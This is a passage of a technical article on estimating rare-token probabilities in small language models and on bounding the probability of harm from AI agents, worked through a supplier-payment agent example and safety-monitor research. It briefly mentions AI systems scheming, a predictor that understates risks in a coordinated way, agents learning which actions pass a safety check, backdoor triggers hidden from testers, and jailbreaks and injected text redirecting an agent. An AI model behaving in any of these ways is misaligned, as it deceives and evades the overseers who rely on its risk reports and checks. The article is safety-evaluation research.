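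In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, Parulekar and Liu repeat the comparison on the same models and prompt distributions without this correction. Their loss is

$$\int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt$$

multiplied by $p^{\alpha - 2}$ so that rare and less rare tokens count about equally. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how the loss treats errors in the two directions. With $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate 1,000 times too high and one 1,000 times too low both cost about 59. With $\alpha = 2$, which gives the Itakura–Saito loss when $\varepsilon = 0$, they cost about 6 and 990.

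They also add a fourth method, which applies splitting to the whitened activations. It uses 2,000 activation vectors, keeps the 40% that bring the target token closest to winning at each level, and takes 900 random steps per level. A probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 levels. The average losses are:

| Layers | $\alpha$ | Independent tokens | Random walk | Decomposition | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
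| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

The importance samplers go from best to worst mainly because they often find no prompt that produces the token and return zero. The exact size of their losses means little, since it depends on $\varepsilon$. With the $\varepsilon$ used for $\alpha = 2$, a zero estimate for a token with probability $10^{-6}$ gives a loss of about 3 million.

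The choice between the other two depends on the penalty. The decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it has the lower loss at $\alpha = 2$, where underestimates are penalized heavily. Splitting is less biased and has the lower loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ for two of the three models. The two methods nearly tie for the two-layer model because splitting does badly on the hexadecimal prompts. Averaged over the other seven distributions, splitting's loss is 19 and the decomposition's is 52.

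Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the search for the shortest vector. The fix improved the results, so the decomposition is somewhat better than the 2024 comparison suggested. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in the search but did not expect them to affect the results.

Which method does better also depends on how rare the token is. The reference values for the rarest tokens are uncertain, because a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a relative error of 48%. But splitting also does better at $\alpha = 1.5$ for tokens that appeared 50 to 200 times, where the references are much more reliable. For the most common tokens, with probabilities above about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the decomposition does better on the two larger models. It is also 300 to 400 times faster.

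### The fitted tail

Splitting needs a formula for the probability density of the activations to decide which random steps to accept. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than the normal, and treat the 512 whitened coordinates as independent. This replaces the decomposition's independence assumption with another one, and the method estimates a probability under the fitted distribution instead of the distribution of prompts.

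They test how much the tails matter with 12 tokens for the two-layer model and hexadecimal prompts, counting the estimates that are at least 1,000 times too low. The number of degrees of freedom sets the weight of the tails:

| Assumed distribution of activations | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 of 12 |
| Student-t, 5 (their default) | 1 of 12 |
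| Student-t, 10 | 6 of 12 |
| Normal | 11 of 12 |

Treating whitened activations as standard normal would therefore be badly wrong for these prompts, but the choice made little difference for Python code and English words. Letting the coordinates share a heavy tail, so that several tend to be extreme together, removed the one failure at 5 degrees of freedom. As with the rope's load, the answer depends on a part of the distribution with little data, here the joint tail of 512 variables.

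Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal this error, because repeated runs of splitting on the same token typically agree to within about 25%. The errors vary far more from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for the decomposition. Both methods may also count as failures some activations that no possible prompt would produce.

Some newer methods avoid the fitted distribution by changing the problem. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Wilson Wu and colleagues (2026) that uses no samples. It calculates how the mean, spread and higher moments of the activations change from layer to layer, and can be more accurate than Monte Carlo simulation even for rare events. But it applies to wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, not to trained language models. Another method, by Dorman and colleagues (2026), samples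 whole answers instead of single tokens, which requires repeatedly generating complete answers. Parulekar and Liu's own results are limited to single tokens, prompts made of independent tokens and models with at most four layers. They say that nobody has tested whether splitting behaves the same way in models of modern size.

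## What this implies for estimating the probability of harm from AI

The experiments in the previous section estimated how often a small language model outputs a particular token. Some proposals for safe AI require the probability that an AI system's actions cause harm in the world, which is much harder to estimate.

### A guarantee relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that uses the world model to check the system against the specification.

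The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A weaker one is an upper bound on the probability of violating it, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. They want at least level 8, where the developer knows how much of the input space remains unchecked. FORM would not qualify, because it gives a single number with no bound on its error.

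### A payment agent in structural terms

Suppose that a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. It counts a month as a failure if the agent's worst mistake costs £100,000 or more. The mistake sends $A$ pounds a day to the wrong accounts for $T$ days, until someone notices. The rope from the first section translates as follows:

| Term | Rope | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Resistance and load | Daily loss $A$ and delay $T$ |
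| Input distribution | How ropes and loads vary | How the size and duration of mistakes vary |
| Limit-state function $g$ | $R - S$ | $\ln(100{,}000) - \ln(AT)$ |
| Design point | 136 kN for both | About £12,200 a day for 8.2 days |

In the terms of Dalrymple and colleagues, the safety specification is that $g$ stays positive with high enough probability. The world model supplies the input distribution and the link from the inputs to the loss. FORM or a sampling method serves as the verifier.

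To get the design point, assume that $A$ and $T$ are independent and lognormal, with medians of £1,000 and 2 days and logarithms with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6. Then $g$ is linear in standard normal space and

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(100{,}000/2{,}000)}{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.6^2}} = 3.91$$

The failure probability is $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ per month, or about 1 in 22,000, and FORM is exact for this model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for a coding agent, and allows a probability of 1 in 20,000 for harm without human malice. The payment agent would narrowly meet a monthly limit of that size.

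### Several plausible world models

The company can't be sure that $A$ and $T$ are independent. Large mistakes might take longer to notice, for instance because they look like ordinary large invoices. If the logarithms of $A$ and $T$ have a correlation of 0.5, $\beta$ falls to 3.22 and the failure probability rises to $6.5 \times 10^{-4}$, 14 times as high as if they were independent.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a bound on harm that holds when nobody knows which world model, or theory, is true. They give each theory $\tau$ a prior probability and update it on the data $D$. Their first bound uses the theory that maximises

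$$P(\tau \mid D) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \tau, D)$$

and takes that theory's probability of harm as the bound. Suppose the data leave a 90% probability that $A$ and $T$ are independent and 10% that they are correlated. The products are $4.1 \times 10^{-5}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{-5}$, so the method picks the correlated theory and returns $6.5 \times 10^{-4}$. The maximisation resembles the search for a design point, which looks for the most plausible case among the harmful ones.

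The theorem guarantees this bound after enough independent observations, but doesn't give the number required. If the correlated theory had a probability of 5%, the method would pick the other theory and return $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$. That would be 14 times too low if the correlated theory were true.

A second version also works for data that aren't independent. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction $c$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the remaining theories. It holds at all times with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if $c$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior is one in a million and $\delta$ is 5%, $c$ must be below $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The method then keeps some very implausible theories,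 and any one of them can raise the bound enough to rule out a harmless action.

Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if the reward is too high. The safety check rejected almost every action when $c$ was small, and when $c$ was large it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Both bounds also hold only if the true theory is on the list. How to correct for errors in a learned approximation of these probabilities remains an open problem.

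### Where the work stands in 2026

Scientist AI, a system proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), would estimate how likely an action is to cause harm and block it if the risk is too high. The paper bounds a different probability, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that repeatedly understates risks in a coordinated way. The bound is $C \times R$. Among predictors with about the same training error, $R$ is the largest fraction that are dangerous before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction.

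They argue that both factors allow a small bound, partly because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The result does not cover honest mistakes, human misuse or agents that developers build around the predictor. It also measures safety against the best conclusions from the available data, which could miss a hazard. LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

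The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is providing £59 million for the most direct attempt to build the tools that Dalrymple and colleagues described. The programme has moved away from its original plan. ARIA said in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that it had cancelled a project to train specialised models because general ones were improving so fast. Ammann writes in the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. ARIA has also dropped a planned round of applications to physical systems and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Guarantees are easier to give for software than for physical systems because software's designers write down the rules it follows.

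### Errors that lower the estimate

The payment model includes only one route to a large loss, but the agent could also pay the same invoice repeatedly, accept a forged change of bank details or leak account data. Ten independent routes, each as probable as the first, would raise the failure probability to $4.6 \times 10^{-4}$. Leaving out a route always lowers the estimate, as leaving out a design point does for a structure.

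The company can check for missing routes by using the agent's permissions to list every way that money or data can leave. It can then add up the probabilities of these routes. The sum is an upper bound on the probability of harm through the listed routes, even if they are related. The safety case for the coding agent uses this rule when it divides its 1 in 20,000 equally between deliberate scheming by the agent and mistakes.

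Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, apply the same idea to each action before an agent takes it. In their example, an agent is about to send two messages to an outside service, one with a 0.45 probability of containing confidential information and the other with a 0.25 probability. A monitor that checked each message separately and blocked anything above 0.50 would let both through. The probability that at least one is confidential is 0.59 if the two are independent, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70. Their monitor computes an upper bound that holds however the messages are related, and so blocks the action.

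A search that can't find the most probable failures also lowers the estimate, as when an attack on a classifier misses the nearest adversarial example. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. In the extreme case, someone could give a model a hidden trigger that testers could not find without breaking a cryptographic code.

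The company could test its search by planting known faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the testers find. If they miss three out of ten, they are probably missing natural faults too. Finding all ten is weaker evidence that the search is thorough, since planted faults may be easier to find. As further checks, the company could run several searches that have little in common and sample from much wider distributions than normal.

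### Errors in either direction

The probability of harm may also depend on many minor conditions, such as invoice layouts, staff workload and the time since the last software update. Suppose there are 100 of these, each a standard normal variable $v_i$, and any departure from its average reduces the distance to failure by $0.01v_i^2$. Each has little effect alone, but together they reduce the distance by 1 on average. The probability becomes about $2.0 \times 10^{-3}$, which is 43 times the FORM estimate. If these departures instead make staff more careful and increase the distance by the same amount, the probability is $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ and the FORM estimate is 80 times too high.

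Tests that vary one condition at a time would show almost none of the shift. Line sampling is a better check because it varies all the minor conditions randomly at once, and a few lines would reveal the shift.

An error in the world model can also make the estimated probability of harm too high or too low. A correlation of 0.5 between $A$ and $T$ made harm 14 times as likely, but a correlation of −0.5 would make it more than 1,000 times less likely. A model can predict ordinary months well and still get this correlation wrong, because few months contain large mistakes. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe to rely on. Recalculating with other distributions shows how much the estimate depends on the model. Ammann also wants systems to check continuously whether new observations fit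 the world model, which would catch errors in common conditions sooner than errors in the tail.

Errors in the world model tend to lower the estimated probability of harm when an agent chooses between many possible actions. A safety check is more likely to approve an action if it underestimates the risk, so underestimates are more common among approved actions than among all the actions considered. The effect grows if the agent learns which actions pass. The company could look for it by re-estimating the risk of approved actions with a separately built model.

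### Where the comparison with structures fails

Unlike the wind on a building, a fraudster may search for the weakest part of a payment system. A distance of 3.91 means a probability of 1 in 22,000 if mistakes are random. If someone can choose the inputs, the distance measures at most how unusual the attack has to be, and the attack may succeed every time. The safety case above puts malice in a separate branch, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues have to assume that attackers can't change how often the monitor's tools fail.

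The input distribution can change without an attacker. If staff start to trust the agent and the median delay grows from 2 to 4 days, $\beta$ falls to 3.22 and harm becomes 14 times as likely. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which people drive more aggressively around self-driving cars after getting used to them.

The payment model has a smooth failure boundary only because it describes mistakes by their size and duration instead of by the invoices that cause them. A single sentence in the text the agent reads could make it send £100,000 at once, and a search may have no series of slightly less harmful invoices to follow towards that one. Measuring distance in the space of a model's internal activations avoids this problem, but the answer then depends on how the tail of their distribution is fitted.

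Harm is also harder to define than collapse. The £100,000 limit doesn't count the harm to a supplier that goes bankrupt because the agent wrongly withheld a payment. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) deals with this kind of failure, in which an agent does nothing forbidden but fails to meet an obligation. Ammann suggests specifying the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, but a payment agent that does nothing also causes harm. An easily measured proxy, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm once an agent optimises for it.

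Records of harm can mislead too. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories about a variable, one that it shows whether harm occurred and the other that it shows whether someone recorded harm. The theories make identical predictions as long as the recording is accurate, so no amount of accurate data can distinguish them.

There is also no long record of AI failures against which to calibrate estimates. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade today. Engineers learned partly from those collapses. An AI agent can build up a record faster because many companies can use the same one. With no failures in $N$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about $3/N$, so showing that it is below 1 in 20,000 per month would take 60,000 agent-months, or 5,000 companies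 each using the agent for a year without one large loss. But the trials would not be independent, because every company's agent would have the same faults, and a new version of the model would make the old record much less relevant.

### What a rough number can still do

The calculation is still useful because the design point describes a specific event, the agent misdirecting about £12,200 a day for eight days, which suggests two remedies. The company could limit the agent's total payments to £10,000 a day, or make sure staff find every mistake within three days. In the model, the payment limit divides the probability of harm by about 2.5, and finding mistakes within three days divides it by about 22.

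This ranking is more reliable than the probabilities it is based on. If $A$ and $T$ have a correlation of 0.5, the failure probability is at least $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ with the payment limit and at most $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$ with the three-day check. An engineer who distrusts both figures could still reasonably choose the check, just as code committees use notional probabilities to compare designs.

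Against a fraudster, the payment limit would rank above the check. A check three days later does not stop someone who can take £100,000 in a single day, while the limit would force the theft to last ten days. The comparison holds only for the kinds of harm in the model, and the two remedies protect against different kinds, so the company would do better to adopt both.

### From an estimate to a bound

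A list of design points gives a bound only if someone proves that every failure lies beyond at least one of the planes through them. An exact solver can prove this for a small neural network, but not for a modern language model. The rules around the model are simpler, so proving something about them is easier. For example, if no mistake lasts longer than three days, a loss of £100,000 requires at least £33,333 a day. All failures therefore lie beyond a single plane at a distance of $\ln(33.3)/0.8 = 4.38$, and the probability is at most $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$. This bound is about three times the estimate for the three-day check, but it holds for any distribution of delays and any correlation between $A$ and $T$.

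A second rule can remove the remaining distribution. If the agent also can't pay more than £30,000 a day, it can lose at most £90,000 in three days, so the specified harm is impossible. This also holds against a fraudster if the fraudster can't disable either rule. Formal verification can help ensure this. Ammann cites a US defence programme in which software components with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a manned helicopter.

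The rule also blocks legitimate large payments. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that when danger depends on what a program does, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones.

Each proof still depends on assumptions it can't establish. The bound of $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$ holds only if the lognormal tail of $A$ is right, or at least not too thin. Both results hold only if staff find every mistake within three days and the £100,000 limit captures the harm that matters. They also cover only money that leaves through the agent's payments. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over finding proofs, trust will come to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to examine most carefully.

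Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much an imperfect world model weakens a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

For an agent that makes 1,000 payments a month, keeping the upper bound on the failure probability below 1 in 20,000 requires $\varepsilon$ to be no more than about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ per payment. To rely on this formula, the company would have to show that its world model is wrong for at most about one payment in 20 million. The true risk could be much lower, because not every error in the model would cause harm.
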